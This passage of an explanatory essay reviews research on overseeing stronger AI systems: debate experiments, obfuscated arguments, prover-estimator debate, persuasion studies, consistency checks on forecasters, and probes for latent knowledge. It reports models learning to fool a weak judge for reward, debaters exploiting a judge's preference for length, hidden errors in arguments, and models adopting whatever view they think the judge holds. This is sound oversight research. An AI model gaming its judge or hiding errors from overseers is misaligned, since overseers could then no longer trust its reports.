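The first clear success came from longer debates between skilled people. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, recruited 19 people, most of them from New York University's debate team. Two debaters read a science fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge could not read the story, but the debaters could show the judge short quotations from it, which the software verified. Judges could ask questions and decide when to stop. Their score came from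 the logarithmic scoring rule, minus a small penalty for each extra round.

The judges chose the correct answer in 84 per cent of debates, compared with 74 per cent of *consultancies*, where a single expert argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. Debates were also about a third shorter. In 46 per cent of the debates that judges got wrong, the debater with the correct answer had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, which a better debater might have found. In 52 per cent of the consultancies they got wrong, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence, and a more skilled consultant would presumably do this more often. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, debate did no better than consultancy.

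Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had more success with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, again using hidden stories and verified quotations. Their debaters wrote 16 versions of each argument and used the one another model rated most persuasive. The table shows how often judges chose the correct answer from two options.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
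|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

More persuasive debaters made the AI judges more accurate, because persuasive skill helped the debater with the correct answer more than it helped the opponent. With consultants, however, greater persuasiveness reduced the judges' accuracy.

These results depend heavily on the verified quotations. A debater who had read the story could show the judge the decisive passage, and the opponent could not deny that it was there. Verified quotations could also show the official what a draft agreement says, but not whether a permanent pause would be a catastrophe.

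### When the judge can see everything

Debate seems to help less when the debaters have no hidden text to quote from. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested this case in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), using subjects such as mathematics, coding and logic. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe the effects in the settings closest to their own as weak or absent. They also point out that comparing debate with consultancy can make debate look better than it is, because an expert who has to defend a wrong answer half the time is an unusually bad adviser.

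In one set of experiments, a model proposed what it believed was the right solution to a programming or logic problem. A critic then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In three of the five pairs of models tested, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Most of the improvement came from a single critique, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

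In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges also did less checking once a critic had spoken, and summarised the objection instead of verifying it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and Elasky and colleagues don't claim that the results apply to subjects where a program can't check the answer. But their two conditions are worth checking in any debate. In a debate about the pause agreement, a judge could verify an objection about a clause, but would have no obvious way to verify one about the value of future lives.

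The gap in ability between debaters and judge also matters. A 2025 study by Engels and colleagues, cited by Elasky and colleagues, compared four oversight games in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but success in all four games fell as the supervised model became stronger.

These experiments test whether debate helps a judge reach a verdict, but developers would also like to train models on the verdicts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker judge model's approval as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without one, and then held up much better. A model trained with an answer key reached 77.3 per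 cent.

When the critic could write as much as it liked, its critiques grew longer and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long texts. The researchers prevented this with a limit of up to 150 words, which also stops critics from explaining complicated objections. They think models trained by debate will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. The researchers could notice the problem in mathematics by comparing the verdicts with the correct answers, but an official training models to write about pause agreements could not make that comparison.

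### When judges already have opinions

People have no opinion about a science fiction story they haven't read, but most readers of a memo on AI policy already have some opinion about the subject. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers. The 68 judges held either mainstream or sceptical views about the disease. GPT-4o argued both sides in the debates and also served as the consultant.

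| Judges' views | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64% | 71% | 63% | 56% |
| Sceptical | 62% | 69% | 59% | 64% |

Debate made both mainstream and sceptical judges about seven points more accurate. Consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate, mainly because consultants talked them out of correct answers. Debate's advantage over consultancy was clear for mainstream judges, but for sceptics it could be due to chance.

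A larger experiment, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), found a similar benefit for people. It used ten little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as supersonic aircraft, and was arranged so that about half of the judges started with a mistaken general belief. Debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Consultancy left accuracy roughly unchanged, at 48.8 per cent compared with 51.3 before. The debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve, but it also ended higher. Combining several people's verdicts in a weighted vote raised accuracy further, to 65.3 per cent.

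Among AI judges, debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 per cent, although that fall could be chance. Carro and colleagues also tested whether people who had read a debate did better on a related question that it had not covered. Their accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent. The researchers describe this as a benefit that transfers, but the difference was not statistically significant.

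### A test without right answers

These experiments all used questions with known answers, but an earlier one did not. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four models debate 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They first asked each model for its view several times, in different words, and kept only the questions on which each model's view stayed consistent. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates.

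Models won more often when they argued for what they believed. This supports the idea that lying is a handicap in debate. But the judge was also a language model, so it may have favored those arguments because it already held the same beliefs.

The judge also tended to pick the same side of a question whichever model argued for it, and did so about 85 per cent of the time in debates where both models spoke at once. Carro and colleagues suspect that the judge's prior beliefs played a large part. But the same pattern would appear if debate worked perfectly, because the side with the better case would keep winning. If the answer were known, researchers could tell these explanations apart by checking whether the winning side was right. For a moral dilemma, they would need other evidence, such as whether judges with different starting opinions reach the same verdict after reading the debate.

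Some of the results clearly had nothing to do with the merits of a position. When the models took turns, the one that spoke second usually had a large advantage. Models also often abandoned their own view if the researchers told them the judge held the opposite one. A model writing for a government official may likewise argue for whatever it thinks the official believes.

### Arguments too long to check

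Even honest debaters and a fair judge can't always expose a false argument. *Debate update* (2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics questions. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They called this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a huge product of two primes. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors, because it has none below some number *X* and none above *X*. The honest debater knows that at least one of those two reasons is false. But anyone who could reliably tell which one, for any *X*, could find the factors, which is extremely difficult, so the honest debater can only say that there is a mistake somewhere.

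Dishonest debaters can use the same trick in ordinary language. They choose a plausible claim that would support their answer and has about a 50 per cent chance of being true even if their answer is wrong. They support that claim with another of the same kind, and so on. Eventually they are either defending something true or relying on so many false claims that they can prove almost anything.

Suppose a memo on the pause agreement contains 1,000 steps about chip supplies, elections and rival governments, and one false step ruins the conclusion. If the official can check 20 steps at random, they have a 2 per cent chance of finding the false one. The other debater's claim that the memo must contain a mistake isn't enough reason to reject it, since a dishonest debater could say the same about a correct memo.

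Banning long arguments would also exclude many honest ones. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system's reasoning can be short even when a version that a person could follow is too long to write out. Similarly, Barnes and Christiano think human experts can be justifiably 90 per cent confident of far more things than they could prove to a layperson step by step, because much of their confidence comes from experience. A diplomat's sense that a treaty will fail, or a philosopher's sense that an argument has gone wrong, may be confidence of this kind.

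### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, offer a partial solution that doesn't require the honest debater to find the mistake. It gives the two debaters different jobs:

- The *prover* breaks a claim down into smaller claims that together support it.
- The *estimator* states how likely each of these smaller claims is to be true.
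- The prover picks a probability that it thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
- The debate continues with that smaller claim, until they reach one that a person can judge.

If the prover hides a mistake so well that neither debater can find it, the estimator can give many of the smaller claims low probabilities. The prover then can't identify a clearly unreasonable probability, so the obfuscated argument fails. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without much more computing power.

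An honest prover can also win, but only with an argument that is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its smaller claims don't greatly change the probability of its conclusion. Suppose an argument depends on ten independent steps. If each step is 95 per cent likely to be true, the conclusion is 60 per cent likely. If each is 90 per cent likely, the conclusion is 35 per cent likely. Few people could confidently say whether a claim about international politics is 90 or 95 per cent likely, so this argument is unstable.

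An argument from many separate cases can be much more stable. Suppose both sides agree that the pause would probably work if most of 99 similar treaties did, and the prover says that 66 of them worked. If the conclusion is false, at most 49 worked, so the prover is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Checking one of the 66 at random would then expose a mistake at least a quarter of the time, and checking ten would do so about 95 per cent of the time. If the prover had said that only 50 treaties worked, a single mistake would overturn the conclusion, and the other debater might have to check all 50 to find it.

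*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) explains a newer version with a similar example about published papers. The opponent can either win immediately by showing that the prover's argument is too sensitive to small mistakes, or dispute one of its smaller claims. Honesty is then each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other does, whereas the earlier guarantee held only on average. Three of the researchers also found and fixed an error in the first version of the prover-estimator proof, which had defined stability incorrectly.

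Both methods reject an argument that can't be made stable, even if it is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety. Requiring stability would exclude a lot of philosophy, because a philosophical argument often fails if any one premise is false. Strategic arguments that draw on many historical cases would do better, as long as people agree on which cases are similar.

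The proofs also treat human judgements of the smallest claims as correct. That is reasonable for a claim about what a clause covers. But when the smallest claim is that people who never exist don't miss anything, two judges may disagree, and the theory gives no reason to trust one over the other.

### Persuasive debaters

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems were more persuasive than skilled people with strong incentives to persuade. According to *gradual disempowerment from ai in competitive debating*, an essay by a competitive debater, the human experts included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who held text conversations about British politics. The AI systems did better partly because they wrote more and faster. When the researchers limited them to roughly human speed and message length, the systems did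 about as well as coached elite debaters.

The people in these conversations heard one persuader and no opponent. That is closer to consultancy than to debate, and Khan and colleagues found that greater persuasiveness made judges less accurate in consultancy but more accurate in debate. So the results from these conversations give more reason to distrust a single persuasive memo than to distrust debate.

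Debate helps such a judge only if persuasive skill helps the truth more than it helps falsehood, which may not be true for conceptual questions. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models gained less from arguing for the truth than people did. True and false claims were equally persuasive when listeners had little confidence in their own view, and false claims did relatively worse when listeners were already confident of the truth. A careful judge should start with little confidence on a question like the pause agreement, so the truth might have no advantage unless an opponent's objections create one.

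Having an opponent argue back doesn't remove the effect of rhetoric either. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had models debate who was guilty in four detective stories. In some versions, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to be longer, use more jargon, contain logical fallacies or keep returning to an early impression. Each of 369 people then read one debate. The rewriting moved verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side whose arguments were rewritten, whether or not that side was right.

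The researchers kept only versions that changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so typical rhetoric may have less effect. Also, only one side used the tricks. Two copies of the same model would probably learn the same tricks, and the effects might partly cancel out.

Debaters can also mislead a judge without making a false statement. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that debaters can steer how the judge interprets the evidence even when the debate verifies the right claim. The official might correctly conclude that the inspectors can't enter rented data centres, but wrongly come to believe that they can't detect anything.

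### Grading the arguments without a winner

The official could use a debate to find the best objections to each memo without deciding who won. Elasky and colleagues found that one critique gave most of the benefit, which suggests that this could take fairly little work. An expert could then rate each objection with Cooper and colleagues' rubric for critiques. The official would not need to decide whether a permanent pause is a catastrophe in order to see that one memo leaves out that possibility.

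The debate could also show the official which disagreements stem from facts, forecasts or values. The official could then report the differences in values openly instead of hiding them in a single verdict.

Carro and colleagues' 2025 experiment on moral questions is a reason to be cautious about the grades. GPT-5 compared arguments that a single model had written for and against its own view. Models won more debates when they argued for what they believed, but GPT-5 generally rated their arguments against their own view as clearer and more relevant. These ratings were therefore a poor guide to what the model believed. None of the four criteria directly measured whether an argument refuted its target, so a rubric focused on refutation might give different results.

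If the debate has no winner, the debaters lose their reason to attack each other. If the official rewards each model for the grade its own arguments receive, both may write polished cases without pointing out the other's mistakes. Rewarding critics for objections that an expert rates as strong would restore some of that incentive, but the models could then learn what impresses the expert. It also wouldn't uncover objections that neither debater thinks of, a particular risk when both are copies of the same model and tend to overlook the same things.

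## What can consistency checks show, and what do they miss?

In a debate, one model tries to catch another in a contradiction. The official can also look for contradictions directly, by asking a single model several related questions and comparing its answers. If two answers can't both be right, the official knows that at least one is wrong, even without knowing which.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed consistency checks as a way to find mistakes in systems that may know more than the people testing them. A *consistency check* tests whether the answers to related questions obey a rule that people can verify. For example, a team can't win the football World Cup without surviving the group stage, so a forecaster who gives Argentina a 50 per cent chance of winning must give it at least that chance of surviving the group stage.

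One consistency test used Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any person. Nobody can say exactly how good a given position is, but even a beginner can see that rotating the board makes no difference if there are no pawns and neither side can castle. Leela scores positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. In 0.6 per cent of 200,000 cases, its scores for rotated or mirrored versions of the same position differed by more than 0.25. Letting the program search eight times as many positions reduced failures by a factor of 3 to 7. Even a system that wins almost every game can therefore be badly wrong about particular positions.

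The same approach works for decisions that people dispute. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then made each suspect's criminal record better or worse. In 78 cases, the model refused bail to the original suspect but granted it to the same person with a worse record. A reader can see this is a mistake without having a view on who deserves bail.

### Three bets on a pause agreement

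Suppose a model makes three forecasts about the pause agreement:

- the companies will sign it, with probability 0.6;
- if they sign it, it will last five years, with probability 0.5;
- they will sign it and it will last five years, with probability 0.4.

The last figure should be 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3. To measure how bad this mistake is, treat each probability as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens. A trader who notices the mistake can make three bets with the model:

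- sell it a ticket on "signed and lasts" for 0.4;
- buy a ticket on "lasts if signed" for 0.5, which the model refunds if the companies don't sign;
- buy half a ticket on "signed" for 0.3.

| What happens | "Signed and lasts" | "Lasts if signed" | "Signed" | Trader's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | +0.4 | 0 | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| Signed, lasts five years | −0.6 | +0.5 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| Signed, ends early | +0.4 | −0.5 | +0.2 | +0.1 |

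The model loses 0.1 for each "signed and lasts" ticket, whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a *Dutch book*. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) builds on the mathematician Bruno de Finetti's theorem that a trader can make a Dutch book against a set of forecasts if and only if the forecasts break the laws of probability.

A trader who doubles every bet also doubles the profit, so a measure of inconsistency needs some limit on the bets. Andrews and Sarkar divide the profit by the total stake. Here that is two and a half tickets, so the result is 0.04. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, instead imagine a market in which prices move against the trader as the trader buys. Their *arbitrage measure* is the largest profit the trader can guarantee in that market:

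V = max [ min Σ ln (*q*/*p*) ].

The trader chooses a new set of forecasts. For each forecast, *p* is the probability that the model gave to what actually happened, and *q* is the probability that the new forecast gives it. The minimum is over all possible outcomes, and the maximum is over all sets of forecasts the trader could choose. For the pause agreement, the best new forecasts are about 0.63 for signing, 0.56 for lasting if signed and 0.35 for both. This gives V = 0.011, which means that the new forecasts score a total of 0.011 higher than the model's under the logarithmic scoring rule, whatever happens.

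Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed when V is at least 0.01. A forecaster who gives an event a 50 per cent chance and its opposite 60 per cent scores roughly that, so the pause forecasts only just fail. The measure is stricter about probabilities near 0 or 100 per cent. Forecasts of 89 and 1 per cent also miss a total of 100 by ten points, but they score 0.057.

### Do consistent forecasters make better forecasts?

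Paleka and colleagues applied ten checks to forecasters built from eight language models. They used questions whose outcomes were known by the time of the study but came after the models' training data. They measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The table shows how strongly inconsistency, on the arbitrage measure, correlated with the Brier score.

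| Check | Questions from forecasting websites | Questions based on news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability, as in the pause example | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same question reworded | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| An event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

More consistent forecasters were usually more accurate, but the strength of this link varied greatly between checks. General ability may explain some of it, since better models tend to do better across tasks. The forecasters' error rates on a general knowledge exam correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, and the ten checks combined predicted accuracy only slightly better than the exam. The conditional check did much better, though some of its lead may be luck because there were so few forecasters and ten checks to choose from.

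Andrews and Sarkar tested how well 15 newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, predicted the next day's movement of 100 share prices. They asked each model 14 logically related questions about each share, all in separate conversations. The guaranteed profit per unit of total stake ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the models ranked in a very similar order on both measures (rank correlation 0.91). Some models may have seen the outcomes in training, which would affect their accuracy.

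The way researchers ask the questions also affects consistency. GPT-OSS-120B became less consistent when the prompt mentioned that the user's phone battery was at 70 per cent. When the researchers put all 14 questions in one prompt, its inconsistency almost disappeared. The official should therefore ask about signing and lasting in separate conversations, because a model that sees all three questions together can multiply the probabilities to make its answers consistent. For the same reason, probabilities that fit together within a memo are only weak evidence in its favour.

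Consistency checks can be run before outcomes are known. Andrews and Sarkar also asked about share prices two, five and ten years ahead, and found three to four times as much inconsistency as for next-day prices. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028. The official could use such checks on the pause agreement today, but would have to assume that the link between consistency and accuracy also holds for questions like that one.

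### Repairing inconsistent forecasts

Even if consistent forecasters are more accurate, making a forecaster more consistent may not improve its accuracy. Paleka and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini's forecasts with the trader's adjusted ones. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used to adjust them, but not reliably on other checks, and they did not reliably become more accurate.

The pause example helps explain why. The trader's forecasts are certain to do better in total, but an individual forecast can do worse. If the companies never sign, the new forecast of 0.63 for signing is worse than the old one of 0.60, and the total improves because the forecast for "signed and lasts" is lower. Someone who cares only about whether the companies will sign therefore has no guarantee that the new forecast will be better.

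Fixing one kind of inconsistency can also leave others in place. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, serious inconsistencies between answers to opposite questions fell from 10.9 to 2.9 per cent, but those between answers to reworded questions rose from 12.5 to 17.3 per cent.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, had more success with a GPT-5.1 forecaster that could search the news. Adjusting its forecasts to be fully consistent improved the Brier score by only 2.8 per cent. A language model without special training also made the forecasts fully consistent, but 4 per cent less accurate. The best method used a small model trained to read the reasoning behind all the related forecasts and revise them. This improved the Brier score by 9.3 per cent and removed more than four-fifths of the inconsistency.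 Without the reasoning, accuracy improved by only 2.7 per cent.

A contradiction was therefore most useful as a reason to look at the evidence again. But Yuan and colleagues also trained their small model on questions with known outcomes, so it could learn which kinds of reasoning to trust. Training on outcomes can improve consistency by itself. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), it reduced a model's violations on the 2028 questions by 15 per cent, although the model got worse on opposites. There are no known outcomes to train on for the question of whether a permanent pause would be a catastrophe.

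### Moral verdicts and parallel cases

Most of the claims in a pause memo aren't probabilities, but the official can still check them in similar ways:

- *Reword the question*, keeping the facts the same.
- *Swap the parties*, for example by exchanging the names of the company that suspects cheating and the company under suspicion.
- *Apply the principle to a parallel case*. If a memo rejects the pause because inspectors might miss a secret training run, the official can ask the same model about a treaty whose inspectors might miss a few missiles.

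van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, ran checks of the first kind on 2,939 personal disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Four models from 2024 and 2025 decided who was at fault. Small edits, such as changing the weather, changed 7.5 per cent of the verdicts, which is about as often as the models changed their minds when asked the same thing again. Retelling the story from a different point of view changed 24.3 per cent.

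The instructions mattered even more when the researchers asked for the verdict first, for the explanation first, or for no particular format. Only 35.7 per cent of verdicts were the same under all three. The forum's verdicts have five categories, including "everyone" and "no one", so some of these changes are between neighbouring answers. The researchers also cite a study by Cheng and colleagues that uses a test close to swapping the parties. Models given opposing versions of a dispute affirmed both sides in nearly half of the cases.

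Parallel cases are harder to test. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, told three small open models to reason as utilitarians, as deontologists (who judge acts by moral rules) or as virtue ethicists (who judge them by the character they express). Each model answered three variants of the same moral question from the same standpoint. The researchers used Gemini and human annotators to translate the answers into logical statements, then checked each pair for contradictions. The share of contradictory pairs ranged from almost none to 78 per cent, depending on the scenario and the school of thought. Some contradictions could come from the translation, or from real differences between the variants, which were meant to bring out slightly different moral tensions.

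This problem affects every check on a principle. *Right vs. Right* (2024) defines moral consistency as keeping to coherent principles across situations, so that situations of similar moral significance get consistent responses. But people can disagree about which situations are similar. The memo's author could reply that one secret training run might decide the whole race, while a few hidden missiles would hardly change the balance between two large arsenals. If that is a good reply, there was no inconsistency. So a failed check on principles may not prove that something is wrong, as a failed check on probabilities does, because the author may be able to justify the difference.

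A model can also be too consistent. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) scored models' moral explanations using Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. Across six dilemmas, every model's consistency was above 0.90 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, while people typically score well below 0.60. The paper treats this as a lack of sensitivity to context. A model that gives the same kind of reason in every case will rarely contradict itself, but it may be missing what makes each case different.

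### Reflective equilibrium

Philosophers use a similar method, which John Rawls named *reflective equilibrium* in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person compares their general principles with their judgements about particular cases. When the two conflict, they revise whichever seems less credible after reflection, and continue until the principles and judgements agree. A utilitarian who can't accept killing one patient and using the organs to save five others might give up utilitarianism or decide that the intuition is unreliable.

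Reflective equilibrium, like a consistency check, starts from conflicts between judgements and needs no answer key. But a consistency check only detects the conflict, and a model can pass it by changing either judgement for any reason, or by refusing to commit itself. In reflective equilibrium, a person decides which judgement has more support, and many philosophers add that the person should also consider rival theories and the best arguments for them. Weighing judgements and theories in this way is much closer to grading arguments than to checking probabilities.

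Critics object that two careful people can reach different equilibria because they started from different intuitions. In the pause debate, one person might end up treating the loss of future lives as a catastrophe and another might not, though both views are internally consistent.

### Looking for consistency inside a model

Developers would like to train models on consistency because it can be measured without knowing the correct answers. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reviews several experiments in which training made models' probabilities more coherent. A more ambitious idea is to use consistency to find out what a model takes to be true, even if that differs from what it says.

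*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced a method called *contrast-consistent search*. It works with a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text:

- Take a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and make two versions, one answered "Yes" and one answered "No".
- Record the model's activations for each version.
- Train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to turn each set of activations into a probability that the answer is true.

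The training minimises the following quantity, added up over all the questions, where *p*₊ and *p*₋ are the probabilities for "Yes" and "No":

(*p*₊ − (1 − *p*₋))² + (min(*p*₊, *p*₋))².

The first term of the loss is zero when the probe's probabilities for "Yes" and "No" add up to 1. The second term rewards confidence, because otherwise the probe could get zero loss by answering 0.5 to everything. If the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

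Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no feature of the questions fits this pattern perfectly, although the hope was that few features besides truth would. For example, a probe could give "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0 whenever the question has an even number of letters, and the reverse whenever it has an odd number. Its loss would be zero, even though its probabilities would not depend on which answer is true.

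The proof shows only that such probes can exist, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments to test whether training finds them. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Many of the probes then learned to tell the two words apart perfectly, and accuracy on whether the reviews were positive fell to chance. In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes learned to predict her opinion instead of whether the review was positive.

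Farquhar and colleagues expect more sophisticated methods to have similar problems. A language model has to predict text by people with many different outlooks, so it probably represents what each of them would say. A probe trained on questions about the pause agreement might find a typical safety researcher's outlook, or a typical investor's. Answers based on either outlook would pass a check on opposites, and probably more demanding checks too.

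### Training on consistent labels

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* describes a labelling method, *internal coherence maximisation*, that also rewards answers for fitting together. The method doesn't use correct answers, yet training on its labels worked as well as training on correct labels for school mathematics and common misconceptions. It was 80 per cent accurate at guessing whether a man or a woman had written a blog post, compared with about 60 per cent for people.

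The researchers also built a test that the method was bound to fail. They counted a poem as good if it mentioned the sun, which the model had no way of knowing, and the method's labels were no better than guesses. The method can only bring out concepts the model already has.

Later work makes the successes look less remarkable. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, found that showing the model examples with random labels closed 53 to 93 per cent of the performance gap between giving it no examples and giving it many correctly labelled ones. The examples seem to help mainly by showing the model what the task is. The team also found that the consistency rule for the misconceptions test relied on the correct labels, so it leaked information about the answers. When they ran the published code on a test of which chatbot reply was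 better, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75 per cent and then fell to about 46 per cent, and without correct answers nobody would know when to stop.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested a related method that needs less compute, along with contrast-consistent search and several others, under harder conditions. In one test, the task was to identify which statements by politicians and others were factually correct, but nearly every method sorted them by political leaning instead. Another test mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political claims about what ought to happen. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and unsure about the politics, but the methods were about equally confident about both. This is particularly worrying for conceptual questions, because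 a verdict on a disputed value would look as certain to a user as a verdict on a sum.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of when training for coherence should succeed. The main condition is that the model already approximates the process that produces the data well before this training starts. This condition is plausible for school mathematics, where most of what people write is right. But if most people are wrong about the ethics of future generations, a model could approximate what they write very well and still be wrong.

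### Coherent but wrong

Consistency checks can't detect a false view that is internally consistent. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150 per cent. The forecast is absurd, but nobody can make a Dutch book against it, meaning a set of bets that guarantees the forecaster a loss.

Even when a check finds a mistake, there are usually several ways to remove it. The model in the pause example could pass the check by changing any one of its three forecasts.

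| Repair | Signed | Lasts if signed | Signed and lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Change the last forecast | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Change the chance of lasting | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Change the chance of signing | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

All three repairs score perfectly. If 0.40 was the only figure backed by good evidence, the most obvious repair discards that evidence.

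Training a model to give consistent answers could make it less accurate. Suppose a model believes nine things about arms control that follow from a popular but false theory, and one true thing that contradicts them. It could remove the contradiction with one change by dropping the true belief, whereas dropping the theory would take nine. Training that rewards consistency would therefore tend to remove the true belief, along with the contradiction that might have led someone to question the theory.

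Paleka and colleagues suggest having a second model search for checks that the first is likely to fail, which would make it harder for the first to pass by learning a fixed list of checks. Such a search could expose a model that had only memorised the right patterns, but it would find no inconsistency in a model that applied the false theory to every case, or in a memo too vague to contradict itself.

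## How can a measure of quality be tested without an answer key?

Suppose the official chooses a method for scoring the pause memos, such as an AI judge or peer prediction. Before relying on it, the official wants to know whether memos with higher scores are better. The official can't check the scores against the memos' true quality, because that is unknown. The official therefore has to test the method on other questions, where something can stand in for the missing answer, and then assume that the result carries over to the pause agreement.

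### Hiding the answers from the scorer

The simplest design uses questions with known answers and withholds those answers from the scoring method. Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, used peer prediction to estimate each forecaster's skill without using the outcomes. They gave higher-scoring forecasters more weight in a combined forecast, then compared that forecast with the outcomes. Across 14 sets of human forecasts, the weighted forecasts were consistently more accurate than forecasts combined by existing methods.

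Peer prediction can find skilled people without an answer key, at least when nobody is trying to game it. Hiding the answers is harder when the evaluator is a language model. An AI judge marking the solution to a well-known mathematics problem may remember the answer or work it out without following the argument. It can't do either with a pause memo, so the test could make the judge look better than it is.

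### Accurate scores and good incentives

Burrell and Schoenebeck hid the true grades when they tested measurement integrity, which is whether each student's reward reflects the quality of their grading. They separately tested whether students could gain by being dishonest.

The first test simulated classes of 500 students, each of whom graded four classmates' work. The simulation set the true grade for each piece of work, but the scoring methods used only the students' marks. The simplest method scored students by how far their marks were from the average mark for the same work. It has no theoretical guarantee of honesty, but with enough assignments its scores matched the students' real accuracy almost perfectly, and did so better than most of the published methods that have such a guarantee.

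But the simple method is easy to exploit. If most work deserves a 7 and a student thinks an essay deserves a 3, reporting a 5 is safer, because the other graders' average is probably closer to 7 than the student's own impression is. In the simulations, students who hedged like this reliably rose in the rankings. The best compromise combined the logarithmic kind of mutual information with a statistical model of each grader's bias and reliability. It measured accuracy fairly well, and none of the dishonest strategies the researchers tried benefited students on average.

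The real course data gave similar but noisier results. However, instructors set only some of its "true" grades, and an algorithm set the rest using the students' own marks. This may make a method that compares each student with the average look more accurate than it is.

An official should therefore test a scoring method twice, once on memos by models with no incentive to game it and once on memos by models trained to raise their scores.

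### Non-experts, experts and a model in between

Another design uses experts as the standard. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed *sandwiching*, in which researchers choose a task that a model does better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts then judge how well the non-experts did.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran the first simple version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. People answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with a model that often made mistakes. Some questions came from specialised exams, and others were about a story too long to read in the five minutes allowed.

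| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best result | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts, estimated | 90% | 94% |

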